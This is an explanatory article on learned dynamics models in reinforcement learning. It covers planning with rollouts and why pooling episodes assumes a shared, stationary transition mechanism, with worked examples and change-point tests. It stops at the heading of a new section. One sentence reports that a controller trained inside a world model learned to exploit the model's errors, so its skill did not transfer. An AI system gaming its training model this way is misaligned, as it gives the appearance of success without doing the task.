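# Stationarity in learned dynamics models: when one transition mechanism fails to carry over to recombined trajectories

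## How a dynamics model is learned and used

A dynamics model is a learned function that predicts a system's next state or observation from the history so far and a proposed action. Engineers use dynamics models to choose actions for robots, simulated bodies and video-game characters, because testing a bad action in a model uses only computing time. Many researchers call it a world model, particularly when it learns from video. That name became common after Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a small agent to play a video game inside a network's predictions of the game, an idea they trace to work from 1990. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, count world models among the prominent examples of a shift in robotics towards systems learned end to end.

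### States, actions and trajectories

Push-T is a simulated task often used as a robotics benchmark. An agent, drawn as a blue dot on a flat surface, has to push a T-shaped block into a target position. The state is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, which here means the positions of the dot and the block, the block's rotation, and how fast anything is moving. An observation is what the sensors record, here an image, and it may leave out part of the state. An action is the move the agent makes at one time step. A trajectory, or episode, is one recorded run from start to end, and the history at any step is all the observations and actions in that run up to then.

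A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write it as π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s, and let it depend on the history of observations when the state is not fully visible. The policy that chose the actions in the recorded data is called the behaviour policy, and it can differ greatly between datasets. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train one model design on several datasets. The Push-T dataset has 20,000 expert episodes. The dataset for a navigation task has 10,000 episodes in which a noisy hand-written rule steers the agent to a door and then to its target. For a two-jointed arm, the behaviour policy was trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial, error and reward. Maes and colleagues require only that the behaviour policy's trajectories cover the environment's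 dynamics well enough.

The transition mechanism is the true probability of each next state given the current state and action, written p(s′ | s, a). Together with the policy and a distribution d₀ over starting states, it fixes the probability of a whole trajectory:

p(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, …) = d₀(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The factors in the product alternate between the policy π and the mechanism p. Replacing the behaviour policy with a better one changes every π but leaves every p the same, so it makes sense to learn p from one policy's records and then use it to design another policy.

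### Training on single steps

About the plainest training recipe comes from Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*. They started simulated walking and swimming robots in random configurations, had them take random actions, and recorded the trajectories. Then they cut each trajectory into tuples (s, a, s′): a state, the action taken there, and the state that followed. Their network f takes s and a as inputs and puts out an estimate of the change s′ − s. They chose the change as the target because successive states are often so alike that the action seems to have almost no effect on s′ itself. Training minimises the squared error, averaged over the dataset D:

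E = (1/|D|) Σ ½ ‖(s′ − s) − f(s, a)‖²

Stochastic gradient descent trains the network by adjusting its weights a little at a time on small random batches of tuples. *Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples* (2026) still uses a network that predicts the change in state from one step to the next.

Cut up this way, the Push-T recordings would give nearly four million tuples, at an average of 196 steps an episode. After shuffling, one batch might put the fifth step of one episode beside the 150th step of another. The tuples don't include the episode number or the step's place in the episode, and the network doesn't receive either as an input. Fitting the network this way therefore requires assuming that a single function applies to all the tuples. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) state part of this assumption in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using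 Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, where they take the true dynamics to be the same at all times.

When the next state is partly random, a model needs to predict its spread as well as a single best guess. The network of Chua and colleagues outputs a mean and a variance for the next state, both of which depend on s and a. Its loss is the negative log probability it assigned to the next state that occurred, summed over the tuples. A confident wrong prediction adds more to this loss than a vague wrong one.

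### Histories and latent states

Single-step training needs the full state, which a camera does not supply. One still picture of a swinging pole does not show which way the pole is moving. In one task from *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018), the cart that carries the pole can even roll out of the fixed camera's view. The paper's system, PlaNet, therefore infers a hidden state from the history of pictures and actions, and predicts how that state will change. Because the network needs some history, its training examples are longer than tuples. Each batch holds 50 sequences of 50 steps, drawn at random from all the recorded episodes. The data handling is otherwise the same as before.

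The hidden state in PlaNet is an example of a latent state, a short list of numbers that a network computes in place of the raw picture. LeWorldModel, a current design, also uses latent states. Its encoder turns each picture into 192 numbers. Its predictor uses the latent states of the last three pictures (only the latest one in the navigation task) and the actions to predict the latent state of the next picture. The model trains on windows of four pictures, with a block of five actions for each picture. The main loss is the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the one that the encoder computes from the real next picture.

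Because the encoder is trained at the same time, it could reduce that loss to zero by mapping every picture to the same point. Maes and colleagues prevent this by adding a second loss term that pushes the latent states towards a spread-out Gaussian distribution. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) describes a model of the same general form, in which a predictor takes the last few latent states and actions as input.

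### Rollouts and planning

A rollout is a chain of predictions. The model predicts the next state from the current state and the first action, then uses that prediction and the second action to predict the state after it, and so on for as many steps as the planner looks ahead. In the model of Nagabandi and colleagues, each step is ŝₜ₊₁ = ŝₜ + f(ŝₜ, aₜ), where the hat marks a prediction. The model receives no real observations after the start, so an error at one step becomes part of the input to the next. Nagabandi and colleagues checked their rollouts on trajectories held back from training, by feeding the model the recorded actions and comparing its predicted states with the recorded ones. This check is useful but narrow, since it covers only action sequences that a robot actually carried out from that starting state.

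Planning uses rollouts to compare action sequences before anyone carries them out. The simplest method, random shooting, draws many sequences at random, rolls each one out and keeps the one with the best predicted result. Most of the recent systems search with the cross-entropy method instead. In LeWorldModel it goes as follows:

1. Draw 300 candidate action sequences from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance one.
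2. Roll each candidate out in the model and compute its cost, the squared distance between the last predicted latent state and the latent state of a picture of the goal.
3. Keep the 30 cheapest candidates, and reset the mean and variance of the Gaussian to theirs.
4. Draw 300 new candidates from the updated Gaussian and repeat, up to 30 times for Push-T and 10 times for the other tasks.

The plan is the mean of the final distribution. Each sequence is five model steps long, or 25 steps in the environment. A single Push-T plan can require 9,000 rollouts. Because the actions are continuous and the first candidates are pure noise, hardly any of these sequences will match something recorded from that position. The method can settle on a plan that is not the best available, and it works poorly with large action spaces, as Maes and colleagues acknowledge. It usually beats random shooting. In PlaNet,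 refining the candidates over several rounds gave better results on all six test tasks than picking the best of 1,000 random sequences.

The agent then executes some of the plan, observes the result, and plans again from there. Control engineers call this loop model-predictive control. It limits the effect of bad predictions because each new plan starts from a real observation. Systems differ in how much of a plan they execute before replanning. PlaNet searches through 10,000 candidates of 12 steps each, executes one action, and then replans. LeWorldModel executes all 25 environment steps of its plan. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) describes an intermediate version, in which the agent executes the first few blocks of actions and then replans.

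### Training a policy inside the model

The other main use of a dynamics model is to train a policy on imagined rollouts, so that the policy can then act without searching for a plan at every step. Dyna, an early algorithm, did this on a small scale by adding single predicted steps from states already visited to the real data. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy entirely inside the model. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a game where the player has to dodge fireballs, and fitted a recurrent network (one that carries a running summary of the history) to predict the next latent state and whether the player dies. The policy, a controller with 1,088 parameters trained on these predictions, survived for about 1,100 time steps on average in the real game, where 750 counts as solving the task. In some of their other runs, the controller learned to exploit the network's mistakes, and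 its skill did not transfer to the real game.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) extended the method in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Their agent, Dreamer 4, was the first to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Its training has three phases. First, the world model learns from recorded video, some of it with actions attached. A policy then learns to imitate the recorded players. Finally, reinforcement learning improves that policy on imagined rollouts, while a penalty limits how far it moves from the imitation policy. Each imagined rollout begins with a stretch of real recorded play and continues with actions that the policy chooses, so the model has to predict the results of the policy's actions after a history produced by a human player.

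### Which combinations the data contain

Whether the model has seen anything like that meeting depends on the support of the training data, meaning the set of cases that occur in it. Suppose that a car's recorder has logged two road conditions and two ways of braking, and that the driver was sensible:

| | Brake gently | Brake hard |
|---|---|---|
| Icy road | recorded | never recorded |
| Dry road | never recorded | recorded |

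The marginal support consists of the states and the actions that occur in the log, each counted separately. Here it is complete, because the log contains both road conditions and both ways of braking. The joint support consists of the state-action combinations that occur, and here it includes only two of the four. A network trained on this log will still return a prediction for hard braking on ice, but the training loss has no term for that combination, so the prediction depends on how the network happens to extrapolate from the two combinations it was fitted to.

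Real datasets have far more cells. If the model takes a history as input instead of a state, each distinct history has its own row, and ten steps with two possible actions already allow 1,024 action sequences. With continuous states, no row ever repeats exactly, so the practical question is whether the data contain similar rows. *AnyGoal* (2026), a study of how world models generalise beyond expert recordings, uses separate statistical tests for marginal support and for joint support across all dimensions.

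The behaviour policy determines which actions are recorded in each state. Random actions, like those of Nagabandi and colleagues, eventually cover every option in the states they reach. The hand-written rule in LeWorldModel's navigation data moves the agent straight towards the door, so the recorded moves at a given spot on the way there differ only by the added noise. The cross-entropy method starts from the same Gaussian regardless of what the behaviour policy did in the current state, so it constantly samples actions that were never recorded there. Even the usual test involves such actions. Maes and colleagues start the agent in a recorded state and set as its goal a state from slightly later in the same trajectory. The data therefore contain one action sequence that reaches the goal, but the model still has to score it correctly against thousands of sequences that the data do not contain.

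Predictions for unrecorded combinations are sometimes good enough. Nagabandi and colleagues' planner produced working gaits even though, as they note, the trajectories it executed looked very different from the random ones used for training. They improved the results by retraining the model on further data collected by the planner. In PlaNet, such extra data helped on all six tasks and was necessary on three. With a fixed set of recordings, nobody can try out the actions that were not taken in a given state, so their consequences remain unknown (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Levine and colleagues regard answering "what if" questions about such actions as the core of learning from recorded data. Training fits a model to the pairings of histories and actions that occurred, but planning relies on its predictions for pairings that did not, and this extension needs a justification.

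## What it means for trajectories to share one transition mechanism

The usual justification for recombining trajectories is that one transition mechanism produced all the recorded episodes, so evidence from any of them applies to the rest. Suppose a Push-T planner starts from the history of episode 12 and considers a push that occurs only in episode 340. If the block had the same weight and slid on the same surface in both episodes, the recording of episode 340 is good evidence of what the push would do in episode 12. If the block in episode 340 was heavier, the recording shows how the push moves that heavier block, and the block in episode 12 may move differently.

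### The conditions

Let pᵢₜ(s′ | s, a) be the probability that state s′ comes next when the agent takes action a in state s at step t of trajectory i. This notation allows the mechanism to differ at every step of every trajectory. *Doubly Inhomogeneous Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions that rule this out. Its intended setting is data about people, with one trajectory per person.

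Stationarity over time means that pᵢₜ is constant in t. Within a trajectory, the same action in the same state gives each outcome the same probability at step 5 as at step 150. Homogeneity across trajectories means that pᵢₜ is constant in i, so that the probabilities at any given step are the same in every trajectory. When both conditions hold, the trajectories have a shared mechanism and the subscripts can go:

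pᵢₜ(s′ | s, a) = p(s′ | s, a) for all i and t

Either condition can fail without the other. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, built artificial environments for all four combinations. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent may see only part of the state.) In a simple version, each observation z is a number between 0 and 1. The environment computes it from the previous two as zₜ₊₁ = w₀zₜ + w₁zₜ₋₁, keeping only the part after the decimal point. The four cases differ in the weights w₀ and w₁:

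| | Constant over time | Changing over time |
|---|---|---|
| Same in every trajectory | one pair of weights throughout | a new pair at each step |
| Different between trajectories | one pair if the first number is at most ½, another pair if it is larger | a new pair at each step, and a different series of pairs for each half |

The agent has to predict which of eight intervals the next number will fall in. Agents did worse when the weights differed between trajectories than when the weights changed over time. Wang and colleagues think this is likely because agents had to remember the first number as well as the recent ones when the weights differed between trajectories.

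The two failures also call for different policies. Hu and colleagues point out that if both conditions hold and the state contains everything relevant from the past, one fixed rule from states to actions is best for everybody. If only homogeneity fails, each person may need a separate rule, but it can stay fixed. If only stationarity fails, one rule can serve everybody but may have to change with time. Their example of both failing is the spread of COVID-19 when vaccines first arrived. The virus probably spread more slowly among the people vaccinated first, and the difference faded as others were vaccinated.

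Planning needs a third condition, because a planner is itself a new policy. Write pᵢₜ(s′ | s, a; π) for the mechanism that operates while policy π chooses the actions. Policy invariance means that

pᵢₜ(s′ | s, a; π) = pᵢₜ(s′ | s, a; π′) for all policies π and π′

Economists call this danger the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas objected to fitting equations to an economy's past and then using them to simulate new government policies. Households and firms plan around the current policy, so a new policy changes their behaviour and the equations that describe it, however well those equations forecast under the old policy.

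Policy invariance still allows actions to have lasting effects. A push that wedges the block in a corner affects everything afterwards because it changes the state. Policy invariance requires only that, given the current state and action, the next state does not also depend on the policy.

### What can vary while the mechanism stays the same

Authors disagree about which of these conditions to call stationarity. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) uses the term to mean that transitions and rewards stay constant over time. It treats the trajectories as independent copies of one process, so it assumes homogeneity without naming it. Wang and colleagues use "stationarity" when comparing steps within a trajectory and "consistency" when comparing trajectories. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*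 (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) studies one long series of episodes and calls the environment non-stationary when it changes from one episode to the next. If i numbers the episodes, that change is a failure of homogeneity across trajectories.

Stationarity has another meaning in statistics, where a time series is stationary if any short stretch of it has the same distribution wherever the stretch begins. In reinforcement learning, as Chandak and colleagues explain, the term means that the environment is fixed. In a Push-T episode, the block is usually away from its target early on and on it at the end, so the distribution of states shifts although the physics of pushing stays the same. The mechanism can also change while the distribution stays the same. Suppose a lamp starts on or off with equal probability, keeps its state on even steps and reverses it on odd ones. The chance that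 it is on is one half at every step, even though the rule for its next state keeps changing.

The behaviour policy can vary as well. A player may improve over a year of recordings, or an engineer may add expert episodes to random ones. Li and colleagues let both the state distribution and the behaviour policy change over time, because neither affects how good an action is in a given state. But these changes affect which combinations of states and actions the data contain, and so how well anyone can estimate the mechanism.

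A state has the Markov property if, once the state and the action are known, the earlier history adds no information about what comes next. A decision problem with such states is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Stationarity is a separate property, which holds if the rule that determines the next state stays the same, whatever that rule depends on. If a timer speeds up a conveyor belt at step 100, the belt's dynamics are not stationary but can still be Markov. In the simplest environment of Wang and colleagues, the latest number is not a Markov state because the next number depends on the last two, but the rule never changes.

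When the Markov property fails, the definition of a shared mechanism has to use a history in place of s. For example, a single picture of the swinging pole doesn't show which way it is moving, and the share of left-moving poles among the recorded pictures depends on the policy that controlled the cart. If s were a single picture, the transition probabilities would therefore seem to change with the policy, even though the physics stays the same. Li and colleagues recommend building the state from measurements at several successive steps. A world model does this when it takes the last three pictures as input.

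### Four hard cases

Suppose a robot pushes boxes in several warehouses, and the state records only positions and speeds. Floor friction varies between episodes but is constant within each one, so stationarity over time holds. Homogeneity fails because the same push moves the same box further on a smoother floor. Policy invariance holds because the friction doesn't depend on how the robot chooses its pushes. Adding friction to the state would restore a shared mechanism, but the robot may be unable to measure it directly and may have to infer it from how earlier boxes slid.

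A robot joint that wears is a worse case, because the wear depends partly on what the robot does. Chandak and colleagues call a change "passive" if outside factors alone cause it and "active" if the agent's past actions do. In their toy example, a robot earns a reward of 8 for walking through its daily task or 10 for running. Running wears the motors, which lowers the next day's reward for both gaits. If each run cut all later rewards by 5%, a robot that always ran would earn about 7.7 on the sixth day, while one that had only walked would still earn 8. A planner that attributes the decline to age will still choose running every day, because running earns more than walking on any given day.

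All three conditions fail for this robot if the state contains only joint angles and speeds. The same motor command has less effect late in a long trajectory and in later trajectories, and even less if the policy has favoured running. All three conditions can hold again if the state also includes the amount of wear and the model has a rule for how each action adds to it.

The example of the user who tires of prompts comes from the Intern Health Study, which both Hu and colleagues and Li and colleagues analyse. An app sends first-year doctors in the United States tips about exercise, sleep and mood. The state consists of a doctor's mood score, sleep and step count, and the action is whether to send a prompt. Stationarity is doubtful because doctors may respond less as the months go by, and a suggestion to exercise could even start to do harm. Homogeneity is also doubtful because the doctors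 differ in specialty, shifts and workload. Adding a count of past prompts to the state would be enough only if the count captured everything that matters about a doctor's fatigue, and it might not, since one doctor might have received the same number of prompts in a week as another received in a year.

When an opponent learns, whether the transition mechanism stays fixed depends on what the environment and its state include. The rules of a board game never change, but if the opponent's reply is part of the transition, the reply to a given move changes as the opponent discovers how the agent plays. If the opponent is a computer program, the state could include the program's current weights, and its learning algorithm would then be part of one fixed mechanism. But if someone describes the agent's new policy to the opponent before the game, the opponent starts with knowledge it had in no recorded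 game. Even if the state includes this knowledge, the planner has no evidence about how the opponent will use it.

### Is the assumption empty?

In all these cases, a fuller description of the state helped. A critic can take this further and argue that the assumption is empty, because some enlargement of the state will make any process satisfy it. Take any pᵢₜ, however erratic, and add the clock and the episode number to the state, so that x = (s, t, i). Then define

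q(x′ | x, a) = pᵢₜ(s′ | s, a) if x′ = (s′, t + 1, i), and 0 otherwise

The function q is the same at every step of every trajectory, because everything that could have made a difference is now among its inputs. Chandak and colleagues accept that any source of non-stationarity can be moved into an unobserved part of the state, which makes the process stationary. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes adding the clock to the state, by replacing s with (t, s), as a common method that earlier work found to improve performance.

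No value of x occurs twice, because each of the nearly four million steps in the Push-T recordings has its own combination of clock and episode number. Each step has one recorded action and one recorded result. The equation for q holds for every step, but without a further assumption, no step is evidence about any other. A planner therefore has no data on what a different action at x would do. The next episode will also have a value of i that the dataset does not contain.

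The assumption is therefore meaningful only for a given description of the state. The description must be coarse enough for states to recur and complete enough for the mechanism to be the same when they do. The trips in the car's braking log share one mechanism if the log records the condition of the road, but not if that column is removed.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell raised a very similar difficulty about causes in *On the Notion of Cause* (1912). He argued that a law of the form "same cause, same effect" is informative only if the cause can happen again. Striking a match can happen again if the description leaves out the exact force. But a cause described fully enough to calculate its effect with some precision will probably never recur, so Russell called the principle "utterly otiose".

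An intermediate description can add only the clock to the state. A state can then recur at the same step of another episode, but a table of values for H steps needs H times as many entries. If the mechanism repeats in a cycle, adding the position in the cycle is enough. *Online Reinforcement Learning for Periodic MDP* (2022) does this for a cycle of N steps and obtains a stationary process in which each combination of state and position can recur every N steps. For a road junction with hourly steps and a daily cycle, evidence from eight o'clock on Monday would then apply at eight o'clock on Tuesday.

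The critic could reply that continuous states hardly ever recur exactly, even without a clock, and that networks cope by giving similar inputs similar predictions, so a network that receives t and i might do the same. This would work if the mechanism at step 51 is much like the mechanism at step 50, or if consecutive episodes are alike. That is plausible for a joint that wears slowly, but not for a floor that somebody picks at random before each episode, because the episode number then contains no information about the friction. Where the method does work, it relies on a substantive assumption about how pᵢₜ varies, which is a weaker version of the assumption that it does not vary.

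Chandak and colleagues adopt one such assumption, which they call higher-order stationarity. Under it, the environment may change, but the way it changes is fixed. In its basic form, the assumption is that a policy's performance in one episode, together with the policy actually in use, determines the probabilities of how well it would perform in the next. They acknowledge that this can fail, for example when a motor wears down without affecting performance until it breaks.

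### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Confidence in a model's recombined rollouts usually rests on three separate claims:

1. The world has one mechanism. On the chosen description of the state, pᵢₜ is the same for all trajectories and steps, and it stays the same under the planner's policy.
2. The data determine that mechanism. Even with unlimited recordings made under the same behaviour policy, only one mechanism would fit them at the states and actions that the planner will consider.
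3. The network has learned it. For those states and actions, its predictions are close to the true probabilities.

In the car example, the first claim can hold without the second. Brakes and tyres may obey the same physics on every trip, but the sensible driver never braked hard on ice, so the log is compatible with any stopping distance for that combination. A million more trips by the same driver would not narrow the range. Finding the stopping distance would require someone to brake hard on ice, or knowledge from outside the log.

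The third claim can be false even when the other two are true, for instance when there are too few recordings or the network is too small. It can also be true when the second is false, because a network may happen to extrapolate correctly to combinations that the data don't determine, as the walking robots of Nagabandi and colleagues suggest. Checks on held-out trajectories cover only recorded behaviour, so they provide little evidence about the second claim and don't test policy invariance, which was Lucas's complaint about economic forecasts.

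A network's own predictions are no evidence for the first claim either. A network f(s, a) has one set of weights and no input for the step or the episode, so it must return the same prediction for the same state and action wherever they occur, whether or not the world behaves that way. A recurrent network also reuses its weights at every step. Its input is a history, so it can give different predictions after different earlier events, but it still applies one function to all histories.

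Suppose a push moves a box 4 centimetres on a smooth floor and 2 on a rough one. Half of the recorded episodes took place on each floor, and the state does not record which floor the box is on. A single-step network trained on squared error will predict 3 centimetres, which never happens. A network that also predicts a spread can do better on single steps, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. But if a rollout draws the result of each push independently, the total after ten pushes will be about 30 centimetres, with a standard deviation of about 3. The real total is either 20 or 40, because the box stays on the same floor for the whole episode, while the rollout in effect redraws the floor for every push.

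## Why pooling episodes needs a shared mechanism, and how to test for one

Pooling the box recordings gave a prediction of 3 centimetres, which is wrong on both floors. If all the boxes had slid on the same floor, pooling would have been the best use of the data. The argument for it has three steps:

1. Every step of every episode has the same transition mechanism p(s′ | s, a), and the next state doesn't depend on anything earlier.
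2. All the recorded results of action a in state s are therefore draws from one distribution, whichever episode and step they come from.
3. The average of many draws from one distribution is usually close to the true value, and the typical error falls with the square root of their number.

*Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference* (2025) relies on the first two steps. It assumes a Markov process whose mechanism is constant over time, so the distribution of the pooled tuples identifies that mechanism. The third step needs more care because successive tuples in an episode are not independent. Hu and colleagues prove a version of it for transition models with a fixed set of parameters. Under some technical conditions, N trajectories of T steps give an error of order √(log(NT)/(NT)). Ignoring the logarithm, the error from the 20,000 Push-T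 episodes would be about 141 times smaller than the error from a single episode.

### Three samples or nine

Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025), in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*, compare pooling across time steps with keeping the steps apart. Certainty equivalence means estimating a model from samples and then planning as though the estimate were exact. Their small example has two states, two actions and three time steps, and the agent has tried each action three times in each state at each step. These are the results of action a₀ in state s₀:

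| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | s₁ | s₁ | s₁ |
| Second sample | s₀ | s₀ | s₁ |
| Third sample | s₁ | s₀ | s₀ |
| Estimated probability of s₁ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If the mechanism may change from step to step, the agent has to estimate the probability for each step separately, using only three samples. If the mechanism is the same at every step, the agent can pool all nine samples, which gives an estimate of 5/9. If the true probability is one half, pooling reduces the standard error from 0.29 to 0.17.

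Pooling doesn't improve every prediction. Suppose a planner has to predict how many times a₀ will lead to s₁ if the agent tries it in s₀ once at each of the three steps. The separate estimates add up to 2/3 + 1/3 + 2/3 = 5/3, and the pooled estimate gives the same total, 3 × 5/9 = 5/3. The errors in the separate estimates partly cancel when added, and the smaller error in the pooled estimate is counted three times. Pooling helps when the planner can choose a different action at each step. If s₁ is the goal, a planner using separate estimates might avoid a₀ at step 1, even though the lower estimate there is probably due to noise.

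The same pattern appears in the sample bounds of Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues. They ask how many samples are enough to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. Let there be n states, m actions and H steps, and let the total reward be at most V. Apart from rounding, these numbers are enough:

Separate estimates for each step: nmH × (2V²/ε²) × [ln(n/δ) + nH ln m]

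One estimate for all steps: nmH × max{(32V²/ε²) × [ln(n/δ) + n ln m], 8nm(H − 1)V/ε}

The second bound is for an endless task in which later rewards count for less. Here, H is the number of steps after which the remaining rewards hardly matter. The proof must account for more sources of error, which makes the constants larger, so it is more useful to compare how the two bounds grow than to compare their values.

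The term nH ln m is the logarithm of the number of policies that can choose a separate action for every state and step. If policies ignore the step, it shrinks to n ln m. With 10 states, 4 actions, 50 steps and δ = 0.05, the square bracket is about 698 in the first bound and 19 in the second. But both brackets also contain ln(n/δ), which dominates when δ, the allowed chance of failure, is very small. Pooling then no longer changes how the bound grows with H. The last term of the second bound reflects a small drawback of pooling. A chain of predictions can use the same sample at two different steps, which makes the two results falsely dependent.

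Both bounds assume the agent can try any action in any state any number of times. In recorded episodes, the behaviour policy has already determined how many samples there are of each action in each state.

### What pooling returns when mechanisms differ

Suppose instead that the recordings come from several mechanisms p₁, p₂ and so on, one for each floor, month or type of person. Let n_c(s, a) be the number of times that the agent took action a in state s under mechanism c. As the data grow, the pooled frequency of each next state approaches a mixture:

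p̄(s′ | s, a) = Σ_c w_c(s, a) p_c(s′ | s, a), where w_c(s, a) = n_c(s, a) / Σ_k n_k(s, a)

When episodes with different transition mechanisms are pooled, the next states recorded after action a in state s follow a mixture of the mechanisms' distributions. Each mechanism's weight is its share of the records at (s, a). A flexible network that outputs probabilities approaches this mixture, and a network trained on squared error approaches its mean.

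The count n_c(s, a) depends on the number of steps recorded under mechanism c, how often state s came up in them, and how often the behaviour policy chose a there. The pooled prediction therefore depends on the recording schedule and the behaviour policy as well as the physics. Suppose 80% of the records of a push come from the rough floor, where the box moves 2 centimetres, and the rest from the smooth floor, where it moves 4. The pooled prediction is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 centimetres. Recording more episodes on the smooth floor would raise it, even though neither floor has changed. If the robot's operator also chose pushes based on the floor, the weights would differ from push to push, which is a form of confounding.

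More data from the same mixture will not correct this error. A single-step check on held-out episodes will also miss it if those episodes contain the same mix of floors, because the mixture is then the best prediction possible from s and a alone.

Pooling can still be worthwhile if the mechanisms are similar. Suppose there are n records of the push from each floor, the results scatter around each floor's average with standard deviation σ, and the two averages differ by Δ. An estimate from one floor's own records has an expected squared error of σ²/n. The pooled average has half that variance but is off by Δ/2, so its expected squared error is σ²/(2n) + Δ²/4. Pooling is better if

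Δ < σ√(2/n)

With a scatter of 1 centimetre and 8 records from each floor, pooling helps if the floors differ by less than 0.5 centimetres. With 800 records from each, they must differ by less than 0.05 centimetres. A difference that is harmless in a small dataset can therefore make pooling a mistake in a large one.

### A simulation in which pooling gets the sign wrong

Hu and colleagues simulated 50 people over 50 steps, in two groups of 25. The state is a single number, and there are two possible actions. The next state is a coefficient times the current state times the action, plus noise. The coefficient is either −0.5 or +0.5, and it changes sign at step 35 in one group and at step 15 in the other:

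| | Up to step 15 | Steps 15 to 35 | After step 35 | Average over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Second group | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Both groups pooled | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.2 |

A regression on all 2,500 records would give a coefficient of about −0.2, the average of −0.5 for 70% of the records and +0.5 for the other 30%. The records count about equally because the state varies equally widely under both values. At the end of the recordings, this estimate has the wrong sign for the first group and less than half the true strength for the second. Its standard error would be only 0.02 or 0.03, which could give an analyst false confidence.

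Allowing for just one of the two differences doesn't help either. Sorting the people into the correct groups but using all 50 steps would still give −0.2 for both groups. Using only the last 15 steps but pooling all the people would give 0, as if the action had no effect.

The sign matters because the reward rises mainly with the state, so the action that raises the next state under one coefficient lowers it under the other. To compare policies, Hu and colleagues continued the simulation from step 50 to step 250, updating the policies every 25 steps. About every 40 steps, each group's coefficient had an even chance of switching sign. Over 20 repetitions, the policy learned from all past data earned significantly less than an ideal one learned with knowledge of the true groups and change points. Policies that allowed only for groups, or only for changes over time, also did significantly worse.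 A policy based on estimates of both came close to the ideal.

Pooling did better in a variant where the two coefficients were 0.1 and 0.9. Both are positive, so the best action in a given state is the same under both mechanisms, and all the data were useful for finding it. A pooled dynamics model would still predict the wrong distances, since any average of 0.1 and 0.9 is too high for one mechanism and too low for the other, but it would get the sign right, which is enough to choose the best action.

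*Learning Sequential Decisions from Multiple Sources via Group-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) varied how much the mechanisms differed between data sources. It measured performance by robust suboptimality, which is zero for the best possible policy. Policies learned from pooled data scored 0.329 on average, and 0.274 when the sources were more alike. A method designed to guard against differences between sources stayed near 0.02 in both cases.

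### Testing for changes over time

With real recordings nobody knows the coefficients in advance, so the data have to show whether the mechanism changed. The test of Li and colleagues looks for changes in the optimal action-value function, Q(s, a). This is the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The test works as follows:

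1. Take a window of recent time steps and a candidate change point u inside it.
2. Estimate Q twice, once from everybody's records before u and once from everybody's records after it. Each estimate is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the state, with separate weights for each action.
3. Measure the difference between the two estimates, either as an average over the recorded states and actions or as the largest difference at any state and action. Multiply it by √(f(1 − f)), where f is the fraction of the window before u, so that very uneven splits count for less.
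4. Repeat this for all candidate points except those near the ends of the window, and keep the largest result.
5. Generate 2,000 artificial results that contain only estimation noise. The fraction of them that exceed the real result is the p-value, and a value below 5% counts as evidence of a change.

This kind of statistic is a CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. To find the most recent change, Li and colleagues start with a short window and extend it backwards until the test rejects stationarity. They then learn a policy from the longest window that passed.

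In simulations of 100 steps with a change at step 50, the test's false alarm rate was about as intended, and it detected abrupt changes more easily than gradual ones. It was less reliable in simulations modelled on the Intern Health Study, where the change came at step 25. When the window began exactly at the change, the test rejected stationarity too often, because the first few states after the change were not yet typical of the new dynamics. The estimated change points clustered around step 30.

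A test on Q is better suited to choosing a policy than to checking a dynamics model. Q changes even when only the rewards change, as they did in two of the four scenarios in the first set of simulations. Q can also stay the same when the transition mechanism changes, if the affected part of the state does not influence the reward. A planner that later used the model for a different goal could then make mistakes even though the test found no change.

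The real data came from the 2018 Intern Health Study. Over 26 weeks, its organisers randomised each doctor every week, with a probability of one in four, to receive messages that encouraged physical activity. Li and colleagues learned policies from the first 22 weeks and used the last four to estimate how many steps a day the doctors would take under each. The ranges below come from two ways of discounting later rewards:

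| Specialty | Doctors | Changes found | Policy from recent weeks | Policy from all 22 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine | 141 | at least one | 8,237 to 8,296 | 8,108 to 8,128 |
| Paediatrics | 211 | at least two | 7,849 to 7,883 | 7,925 to 7,960 |
| Family practice | 125 | none | 7,984 to 8,063 | 7,984 to 8,063 |

Li and colleagues summarise the benefit as about 100 extra steps a day in some specialties. In emergency medicine it was about 130 to 170 steps, or roughly 2%. The timing of the cut seems to have mattered, because discarding the data before a randomly chosen week gave about the same result as keeping everything. But in paediatrics, the policy from recent weeks was worse by about 40 to 112 steps. Li and colleagues think the doctors' responses changed twice and ended up much as they had been before the first change, so by keeping only about the last five weeks, the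 method discarded earlier data that had become relevant again. All these figures are estimates from existing records, since no doctor received messages under any of the new policies.

### Sorting the trajectories as well

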